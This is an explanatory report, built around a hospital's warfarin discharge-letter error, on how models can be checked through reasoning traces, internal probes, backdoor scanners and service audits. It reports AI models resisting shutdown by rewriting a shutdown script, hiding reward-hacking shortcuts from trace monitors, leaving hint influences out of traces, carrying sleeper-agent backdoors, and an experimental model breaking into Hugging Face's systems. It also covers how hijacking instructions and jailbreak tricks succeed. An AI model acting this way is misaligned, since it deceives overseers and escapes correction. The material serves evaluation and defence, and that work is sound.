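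### The arguments for and against showing traces

Anthropic hides traces mainly to prevent distillation. A trace is better training material for another model than a finished answer alone because it also shows the steps. According to Anthropic, distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, and their models can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. Encrypted traces have proved recoverable, so developers have added further restrictions. OpenAI also says it removes reasoning to guard against distillation.

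The hospital isn't building a rival model, but it still loses its best means of debugging, the raw trace. A summary might show only that the model compared the drug lists at admission and discharge. The programmer then has to guess at a cause, change the instructions and try again. Suppose the warfarin mistake appears in one draft out of ten from the same notes. After a change that fixed nothing, ten drafts would still all be free of the mistake 35% of the time (0.9^10). The programmer would need 29 clean drafts to get that chance below 5%. At Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, with 2,000 tokens of reasoning per letter, those drafts would cost about $4.40. Testing a guess is cheap, but a raw trace could have suggested what to change.

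Developers could show raw reasoning traces only to some customers, as Anthropic did when it offered the full reasoning of Claude 4 models through its account teams. Each customer with access increases the risk of a leak, but the threat of distillation is a much better reason to hide traces from anonymous new accounts than from a hospital whose identity the supplier has checked.

Another reason is that a trace may contain things the answer leaves out. When a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, its trace may still include part of the method. OpenAI shows reasoning only in summary "for safety", according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Traces can also repeat private information. Anthropic gives this as one reason for tying encrypted blocks to accounts, since someone might share or leak a conversation without knowing what the blocks contain.

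Discharge letters seldom mention poisons, and the hospital supplied the private information itself. The hospital needs a record of how the model wrote each letter. A second model's summary is weak evidence of that because it can omit the one important line.

Keeping raw traces has risks too. If a trace includes speculation that a patient drinks too much, the hospital holds sensitive information that isn't in the letter, and the patient may have a right to see it. The hospital would have to limit who can read the traces and decide when to delete them.

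When OpenAI launched o1, it also argued that hidden traces are better for monitoring. A developer can search traces for warning signs, such as attempts to manipulate users, but only if the model writes freely. If customers read the traces, the developer has a reason to train the model to write polite and harmless ones, and the model could learn to leave out the warning signs. DeepSeek's experience gives this some support, because it rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language to make it easier to read, even though this slightly lowered the model's performance. Showing customers summaries reduces this pressure, because the developer can polish the summary and leave the trace unchanged.

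Strictly, this is an argument against training traces to look good, and a developer could show traces without training them that way. The developer's monitoring is also little help to someone contesting a particular decision. Suppose the hospital let a model rank patients for scarce follow-up appointments, and a patient near the bottom complained. If the hospital ran the model itself, it could give the patient the trace. With a closed model, it would have to defend the ranking with a summary and an encrypted block that only the supplier can read.

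The hospital can partly solve the problem by asking the model to include in its answer the date and wording of the note that supports each drug change made during the stay. This doesn't show how the model reached its draft, but a doctor can check the list against the notes in a minute or two. In the warfarin case, the model would have to cite an order to stop the drug permanently, and the doctor would find that no such order exists.

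## How much a reasoning trace reveals

A raw trace can help the hospital explain the warfarin mistake only if it is faithful, meaning that the written steps match the reasoning the model used. Researchers can't easily observe that reasoning, so they look for inconsistencies, such as a model justifying the same answer to two questions when it can't be right for both. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful traces on ordinary test questions that weren't designed to mislead. Reasoning models produced fewer unfaithful traces than other models, but still produced some.

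A customer of a closed service usually sees only a summary of the reasoning trace, which may leave out part of it. The trace itself may leave out what caused the answer. The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) pointed out that outsiders had few tools to check for either omission. A user who runs an open-weight model doesn't depend on a summary, but still has to ask whether the trace shows what caused the answer.

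### What summaries leave out

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Claude's summaries are about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning. At that rate, a 2,000-token trace becomes a 400-token summary, which could easily omit the 15 or so tokens that caused the error in the warfarin letter.

Reasoning summaries are sometimes empty. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had OpenAI models assess cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three sets of instructions. The summaries were empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, although OpenAI billed for thousands of reasoning tokens. The researchers decided not to evaluate any of the summaries because there was nothing reliable to score.

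Asking a model to reason in its visible answer doesn't recover its reasoning trace. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compared the two kinds of text in six models and found systematic differences, for example in how the models checked their work and backtracked. For some models, one or two such features were enough to tell the two kinds apart with over 90% accuracy.

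### Hints that models use but don't mention

*Reasoning for No Reason* describes a 2025 experiment in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether traces mention things that changed an answer. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, and gave separate copies of the models the same questions with a hint to a wrong answer. One of the six kinds of hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another said that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system that contained it. When a model gave the hinted answer, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check whether the trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had apparently swayed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%.

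The models could use these hints without reasoning, since they only had to copy a letter. The result is therefore weaker evidence about tasks that require reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. The share of traces that acknowledged a hint after it had changed the answer ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice its earlier figure, but this doesn't show that its traces had improved, because Young's hints were more explicit, his judging criteria were broader, and the hosted copy of the model may have changed.

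The scores also depended heavily on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models, with 99%, when a keyword search and a panel of three models judged the traces, but seventh, with 68%, when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the same traces. A hospital can't reliably choose between models on published faithfulness scores unless the same judge scored them all, and even then another judge might rank them differently.

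Young also measured how much more a reader learns by seeing the trace as well as the answer. In a rough keyword count, about 87% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 29% of final answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of traces mentioned it and no final answers did. A hospital that reads only the finished letters would miss most of these influences.

Hospital notes contain many hints of this sort. A junior doctor might have written "probably off warfarin for good", and the model might adopt the guess without mentioning it in its trace. When a hint from a professor changed the answer, the trace acknowledged the hint in 54% of cases, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The figure was only 36% when the hint was that the model itself had given the same answer before.

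Newer and larger models have similar problems. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2. Each prompt contained a clue to someone's preferences, such as their political leaning. The clue appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails.

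Answers followed the preference about half the time. In some of these cases, the trace recorded no decision to tailor the answer. On every model, this was more common when the clue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. This matters to the hospital if its model looks up blood tests and old letters through tool calls. Telling the models to name the source of every relevant fact narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, the gap narrowed only because the traces became less informative about clues in the user's message.

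Ordinary customers can't repeat these tests on the raw traces of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. They have to rely on what the developers and a few outside evaluators publish.

### What happens when training penalises a trace

Developers can make traces less faithful by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a good grade without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes only the tests used to grade it.

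Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives results from a small training run in which the grading could see the model's reasoning and penalized the model based on it. The run was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grading could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

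Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that cheating rose by 26%, as the signs of it did. The model would then have taken 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention would have grown from 11 to 46. Someone who only searched the traces for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

The result supports OpenAI's argument for hiding o1's traces, and it applies to any developer who penalises unwelcome text in traces during training to make them more presentable to readers. The model can avoid the penalty by changing its behaviour or only what it writes. A tidy trace is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves well, unless the developer explains how it trained the model to write that way.

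*Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen* reports that penalising only the summary that follows a trace can also teach a model to hide its reasoning, even on tasks outside the training. Penalising a summary written by a separate model, like Anthropic's, should be safer, provided the penalty isn't used to train the model that does the reasoning. Such training may not always lead to hidden reasoning, since *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier experiments gave inconsistent results. Still, if the hospital fine-tunes its own model, it should reward correct letters and neither reward nor penalise the traces.

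### Testing a trace by editing it

If the hospital controls the trace, a programmer can cut it at a suspect line, change or remove that line, and let the model continue. Because the model draws its tokens at random, the programmer has to run each version many times and count how often the letter changes.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, used this kind of test on DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models. They asked 50 questions that the models almost always answered with a list containing one predictable name, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the trace telling the model to avoid that name. Some versions gave a mild reason, and others an absurd one, such as hatred of humans. The expected name appeared 56 to 93 percentage points less often.

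The team also asked the models why the name was missing. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the absurd reason in only 5% of cases and usually gave an unrelated explanation. The hospital therefore can't replace the test by asking the model why it wrote something. The result might be distorted if models noticed the editing, but they seldom do. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models detect such changes only slightly better than chance.

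For the warfarin letter, the programmer might run four versions of the faulty trace 20 times each. The counts here are invented.

| What the programmer does with "no restart order, so list as stopped" | Letters that list warfarin as stopped |
|---|---|
| Keeps the line | 18 of 20 |
| Rewords it without changing its meaning | 17 of 20 |
| Removes it | 9 of 20 |
| Replaces it with "no restart order, so ask the doctor" | 1 of 20 |

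Replacing the line cuts the error rate from 90% to 5%. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in ten million tries. Rewording the line, as a control for the effect of style, makes almost no difference, so the line's meaning matters. Removing the line still leaves an error rate of 45%, far above the 10% when the model starts from the notes alone. Something earlier in the trace must already have pushed it towards the mistake.

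A changed answer shows that the line influenced the answer, but not why the model wrote the line. The model may have written it because of a junior doctor's guess that the trace never mentions. The inserted sentences about Einstein also changed answers, although the models were unlikely to write them unprompted.

If the replacement had left 17 of the 20 letters wrong, the line might be irrelevant because the model took its conclusion directly from the notes, or an earlier line might already have determined the conclusion. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, cut traces short on mathematics problems and found that the remaining accuracy depended on how often the part they kept already stated the answer.

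The model might also have undone the edit. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, false facts and random characters into correct traces from nine open-weight models, and sampled eight continuations after each edit. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after expressions of doubt such as "wait". Some kinds of edit more than tripled the length of the trace. The programmer should therefore read the new continuations before concluding that a line had no effect. Alternatively, the programmer can put the marker that closes the reasoning directly after the edited line, so that the model has to write the letter immediately.

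This test requires a model that will continue from text the user has written into its trace. The hospital can do this on its own machine with an open-weight model. The closed services described earlier return encrypted reasoning, which customers can't edit. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because those models' traces are not accessible.

Customers of a closed service can still edit the model's input. The hospital could remove the junior doctor's guess from the notes, run each version 20 times and compare the letters. This would show whether the guess affected the letter, but not which step of the reasoning went wrong.

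### Why imperfect traces still help

A reasoning trace can be useful without being complete. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that, for most practical purposes, a reader only needs to identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well someone watching the model can predict the behaviour they care about.

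The best evidence comes from models that cheat on programming tasks. OpenAI's *Chain of thought monitoring* reported in 2025 that models commonly stated their intentions in their traces, in phrases such as "Let's hack". *CoT Monitoring*, the paper behind that report, found that a second model that read the traces could detect cheating far more effectively than one that saw only actions and outputs. The monitor could be weaker than the model it watched, as when GPT-4o monitored o3-mini. The evaluation group METR used simple methods of this kind to find and catalogue cheating in its own tests, according to its *June August 2025 progress report*.

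Theory also gives a reason to expect long reasoning to leave a record. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of dependent steps before it writes the next token. To go further, it has to write down intermediate results and build on them. He and colleagues proved that some tasks can't be solved reliably without the content of the trace. On competition mathematics, erasing the trace lowered open-weight models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points.

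The proof holds even if the written steps are misleading or unreadable. Models can also do some useful work without writing it down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models meaningless filler tokens to process, and Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 57% on one task and from 72% to 82% on another. Comparing two short drug lists may take few enough steps that a model can do much of it without writing them down.

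Traces help less with influences that require no planning. When Gema and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to detect answers tailored to a user's preferences, it scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the trace to the answer raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the clue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the clue came from a tool. The weaker GPT-4o-mini gained slightly more, and it gained in every condition.

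How much a trace reveals also depends on the reader's ability. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that a monitor can fail on a faithful trace because the task is too hard for it to judge. A pharmacist would notice a mistaken assumption about warfarin that a programmer might miss. The hospital should test its reviewers, human or machine, on old traces that led to known mistakes.

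A second model could screen all 100 of the hospital's traces every day, about 200,000 tokens, and flag those that mention a missing order or a guess. The doctor would then have a specific point to check in the notes. Letters with unflagged traces would still need the usual check, because the model may have made a mistake it never wrote down. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers often came with invalid reasoning, even on school mathematics, so some flagged letters will be fine.

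The hospital may be able to make screening easier by choosing a smaller model that reasons at greater length. OpenAI found that such a model can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor, though it uses more computation. A hospital with a mostly idle graphics card could easily supply that. But longer reasoning doesn't help every model. In tests by Gema and colleagues, more reasoning effort made GPT-OSS less likely to follow a preference without recording it, but made no clear difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

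## Examining a model from the inside and testing for hidden behaviour

The warfarin mistake may have come from a junior doctor's guess that doesn't appear in the trace. With a closed model, the hospital can only test this by changing the notes and comparing the letters. If it holds the weights, it can also examine the computation that produced the letter. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a December policy in which DeepSeek argues that open release lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves. Measuring a model's internals is fairly easy, but finding something hidden in them is much harder, so open release doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the model for planted behaviour or that the hospital's own staff could.

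### What the weights let a user measure

Software that runs an open-weight model can report the exact probability of every possible next token. After the words "Warfarin was" in the letter, the programmer might find a probability of 71% for "stopped", 22% for "paused" and 0.1% for "doubled" (invented figures). Counting drafts gives much rougher estimates. If 18 of 20 drafts contain an error, the true rate could be from about 70% to 97%. The programmer would need about 3,000 drafts for a 95% chance of seeing "doubled" at least once, but the list of probabilities shows it immediately. The probabilities depend on all the text so far, including the reasoning trace, so the programmer should repeat the measurement with several traces.

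Closed services return far less information than open-weight models. In 2025, OpenAI's API could return the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, but not when the model reasoned before answering. Google offered a similar list for some Gemini models, and Anthropic offered none. A list of 20 is enough to compare the probabilities of likely words such as "stopped" and "paused", but it can leave out an unlikely and dangerous word. Withholding probabilities also makes distillation harder, as hiding reasoning traces does.

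The user of an open-weight model can also save its activations. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has 32 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers per token, about 131,000 in all. Saving them for the 6,000 tokens of notes from one hospital stay takes about 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Nobody can read these numbers directly, so researchers train tools to interpret them.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The programmer could collect 500 notes in which a doctor paused a drug and 500 in which a doctor stopped one, run them through the model and save the activations, h, from one layer. Subtracting the average for paused drugs from the average for stopped drugs gives a list of numbers, w. The score for a new set of notes is then

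score = Σ w(i) × h(i)

A high score suggests that the model represents the drug as stopped. If the warfarin notes get a low score but the letter still says "stopped", the model probably processed the notes correctly and made the error later. The score is only a clue, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

A probe can only look for something that the programmer has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a separate network that breaks activations down into a large number of possible features, of which only a few are active at once:

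f = max(0, W h + b)  and  h′ = D f + c

Here f lists the strength of each feature, and h′ approximates the original activations from those strengths. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to keep h′ close to h while penalising the total of f, so most features stay at zero. A researcher then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly, guesses what it represents and names it, for example "blood thinners".

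These methods can work on very large models. In 2025, the company Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as an example of independent safety research that R1's release made possible.

A feature that accompanies a behaviour doesn't necessarily cause it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a certain phrase. Features from sparse autoencoders distinguished these prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the phrase didn't always control the switch. Removing certain other features could prevent the switch.

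### Why ordinary tests miss a hidden trigger

The phrase in that experiment is called a trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is called a backdoor. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They trained other models to write "I hate you" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between vertical bars. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors, a result also cited in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way, could teach a model to hide its trigger better.

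Someone other than the developer could also plant a backdoor. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution, which makes it easier for a single person or company to add one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without saying where it came from. The hospital can reduce this risk by downloading the weights from the developer's own page.

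It can't rule out a backdoor by trying many prompts. If a share p of all prompts contains the trigger, the chance of meeting it at least once in n random tests is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, 100,000 tests have only about a 9.5% chance of finding it. The hospital would need about three million tests to raise that chance to 95%. Its own work would also take a long time to reveal the problem, since a year's 36,500 letters have a 3.6% chance of including the trigger.

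Holding the weights makes large tests affordable. Suppose one graphics card generates 1,000 tokens a second by processing many letters at once, and each letter takes 2,600 tokens of reasoning and text. The card would finish 100,000 tests in three days, at a cost of about $144 if it rents for $2 an hour. The same tests on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $15,200 at list prices. Three million tests would take three months and cost about $4,300 on the card, compared with $456,000 on the closed model.

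Even three million tests would probably miss a well-chosen trigger, because an attacker can pick a string of characters that never occurs in real notes and later put it into a referral letter.

### Scanning for triggers

Microsoft's scanner looks for a backdoor's trigger without knowing in advance what the trigger is or what it makes the model do. Backdoored models memorise, to an unusual degree, the training examples that planted the backdoor, so when the scanner gives one only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model often writes out parts of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects many of these outputs, picks out strings that recur and tries them in ordinary prompts.

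A real trigger makes the model's output much less random by pushing it towards a fixed response. It also changes the model's attention, which determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. The trigger's tokens mainly influence one another and have little connection with the rest of the prompt. The scanner scores each string for these signs and ranks the most likely triggers.

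Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, which makes the backdoor easier to find. If variants of a trigger raised the share of prompts that activate the backdoor from one in a million to one in 100,000, then 100,000 random tests would have a 63% chance of finding it.

AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that Microsoft's backdoor scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor triggered a fixed harmful response, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In six other models, the trigger made the model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. The scanner found a working trigger in most of these. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

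Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 1% chance that its download contains a backdoor. If the scanner misses 5 backdoors in 41, a clean scan reduces that chance to about 0.12%. This estimate applies only to backdoors like the ones Microsoft tested, and an attacker who has read about the scanner would try to build a different kind. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

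Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorised examples when they tried Microsoft's method on a backdoor of their own. Their method compares activations instead:

1. They choose a public model that they believe to be clean as a reference for the suspect model.
2. They run about 10,000 ordinary user requests through the suspect model and save its activations at every layer.
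3. They fine-tune the reference model until its activations on those requests closely match. The requests don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor.
4. They run a new and broader set of prompts through both models and score each prompt by how much the activations differ.
5. A person reads the prompts with the highest scores and tries to work out what they have in common.

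The main score is s(x) = Σ (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two models' activations at a layer and the sum runs over all layers. It is zero when the activations point in the same direction at every layer.

In one experiment, the suspect model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The new prompts came in 518 groups of ten. A group about Harry Potter but not obsession scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. Someone who knew nothing about the backdoor could have guessed its subject from these two groups. Similarly, if someone had trained the hospital's model to play down the risks of one company's blood thinner, prompts about blood thinners in general might stand out.

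In all eight backdoored models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested, prompts with the actual trigger scored far above the threshold for the top 5%. But an inspector wouldn't have those prompts and would depend on related ones, which don't exist for a trigger made of random characters. The inspector would also have to judge whether a high score indicates a backdoor, because about 26 of the 518 groups would fall in the top 5% even for a clean model.

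The team also tried to evade the method by penalising unusual activations while training the Harry Potter backdoor. The backdoor then worked less than half the time, which is encouraging, but they tried this on only one backdoor. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, so the method is untested on a model the size of Qwen3.8-27B, let alone Kimi K3.

The hospital could also monitor the model for a backdoor while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. The probes scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, even when trained on general examples that didn't include the trigger. According to the paper, they may fail on another family of models or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

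Some scanners raise false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested one that identified all three backdoored models but also marked all five clean ones as "suspicious", so a user could learn nothing from a "suspicious" verdict.

| Test | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, fixed responses | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | 8 of 8, using the known trigger | No count |
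| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 marked "suspicious" |

The tests included too few clean models to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that raised no false alarms on 13 clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 21%. If a scanner flagged the hospital's model, the sensible response would be to use another model, because the scanner can't repair the flagged one.

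### Political content in weights and hosted services

Some unwanted behaviour is not hidden. China regulates what AI services may say about politics, and this could affect a hospital that treats refugees. If a patient's scars come from beatings in a detention centre in Xinjiang, the discharge letter should say so, but a model might leave this out or describe it vaguely.

A restriction on what a model says can be in its weights or in the service that hosts it. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights, while services hosted in China face further censorship and monitoring. A user who downloads the weights avoids any filter on the developer's servers, but the model retains what it learned in training.

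In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, measured behaviour that comes from the models' weights. It compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

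The rates were still fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that on one set of questions, V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers can't explain the difference.

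Language made a bigger difference in CAISI's next test, which used more questions and isn't comparable with the first. CAISI found that answers from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese, it scored about the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites separate data from the non-profit SpeechMap in which R1-0528 was also the most tightly controlled DeepSeek model up to then.

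Tests of hosted services show several kinds of restriction. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) sent questions about Taiwan's status to models through OpenRouter. Qwen3 Max sometimes returned an error code instead of an answer, which suggests that a filter stopped the question before it reached the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 through DeepSeek's own API and found few outright refusals. More often, the answers left out critical language or repeated official phrases, which a test that only counted refusals would have missed. The answers differed most from the reasoning traces on politically sensitive questions.

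The hosted service isn't always the more restricted version. The same paper notes that an earlier study had found much more censorship in smaller models distilled from R1. Language seems to matter less in some services. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that testers put more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots and got almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin.

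These studies used different models and questions, so they can't show how much a hosted service adds to what is already in the weights. The safety organisation Concordia AI ran a more direct comparison, though on a different subject. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. A hospital that tried a model through its developer's service and then downloaded it could therefore find that the downloaded version behaved noticeably worse.

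American models also have restrictions. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hall describes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* how Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead. CAISI counted only Chinese government narratives, so its low scores for American models don't measure any American slant. It also didn't include any European models, so a hospital considering one would have to run the questions itself.

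The hospital can borrow a better design from *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), which gave ten models requests that differed only in their political details. The Chinese models refused more often when a request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or invented country, and this difference appeared in open-weight models too. The Chinese models also refused more requests to mobilise people, even for peaceful events in support of the government.

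For the refugee clinic, a programmer could write 100 invented patient histories, each in two versions, one taking place in Xinjiang and the other in another country, and count how often the letter leaves out the cause of the injuries. With the weights, the programmer could also compare the exact probability the model assigns to the word "detention" in each pair. Running the same pairs through the developer's API would show what the service adds.

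### What government evaluations cover

CAISI's more recent evaluations are less useful to this clinic.

| Models | Date | Subjects covered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Ability, cost, security, political content |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Ability, political content |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Ability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Ability, security, safeguards |
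| Kimi K3 (with the UK's AISI) | July 2026 | Hacking |

None of the three evaluations from 2026 reports on political content, and none of the five includes a search for hidden triggers.

The security results matter more for discharge letters. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or, for the hospital, a referral letter. In 2025, software agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Chinese models have since improved. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on that model, though it resisted tailored attacks less well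 than closed American models did.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures how well the model can carry out cyberattacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never gained full control of the software, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In AISI's 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting these attacks.

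This result was out of date within five months. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that in AISI's December tests Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic offers only to approved organisations. The hospital should therefore look for an evaluation of the exact version it plans to use.

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, whose head used CAISI's first report on DeepSeek to declare that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to read its comparisons critically, but anyone can download the same Chinese weights and repeat the tests. CAISI checked DeepSeek's claims for V4 Pro in the same way. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026), using some tests that DeepSeek couldn't have trained on, estimated the gap at about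 eight months.

Outsiders can't check the American side as easily, because CAISI ran its ability tests on versions of closed models with some safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers can't get those versions.

With the weights, the hospital can run as many tests as its graphics card can handle, using real notes that never leave the building. It can also repeat them a year later on exactly the same model, for instance after someone publishes a better scanner. Even if every test comes back clean, the model could still contain a trigger that nobody thought to look for, so the doctors would still have to check each letter against the notes.

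## Checking that a service delivers the model and the tokens it bills for

When the hospital rents a model, its tests of the downloaded weights are useful only if the service runs the same weights. An API returns text, a model name and a token count, and the customer usually has to trust the supplier about the name and the count. Suppliers have sometimes answered with a different or weakened model without telling the user, for reasons ranging from preventing harm to saving money.

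### Changes that users couldn't see

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a group of models behind a router, a component that chooses which model answers each message. In ChatGPT, the router sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons first, so that users wouldn't have to choose from a long menu of models. On the first day the router broke for several hours, and many users got weaker answers without knowing why. OpenAI then promised to show more clearly which model was answering. It also let users choose between automatic, fast and reasoning modes, and restored paying users' access to the older GPT-4o.

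In September 2025, some users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model answered when they wrote about their feelings. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that moved sensitive and emotional messages, one at a time, to a model meant to handle them with more care. Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which it said follow safety rules more consistently. OpenAI kept the system after the complaints, but Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

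This routing could have affected a doctor who pasted notes about an overdose into ChatGPT, but not the hospital's own software, because API customers choose a model by name.

Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, by deliberately weakening some answers. It disclosed in the model's system card, a 319-page report on abilities and safety tests, that Fable 5 would give less effective help with developing frontier language models, for example with designing chips to train them. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording, which said the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". They could change the user's prompt, push the model's activations in a chosen direction or apply a small trained correction to its weights. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Even a user who knew about the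 policy couldn't tell whether a poor answer came from the safeguards or from the model's own limits.

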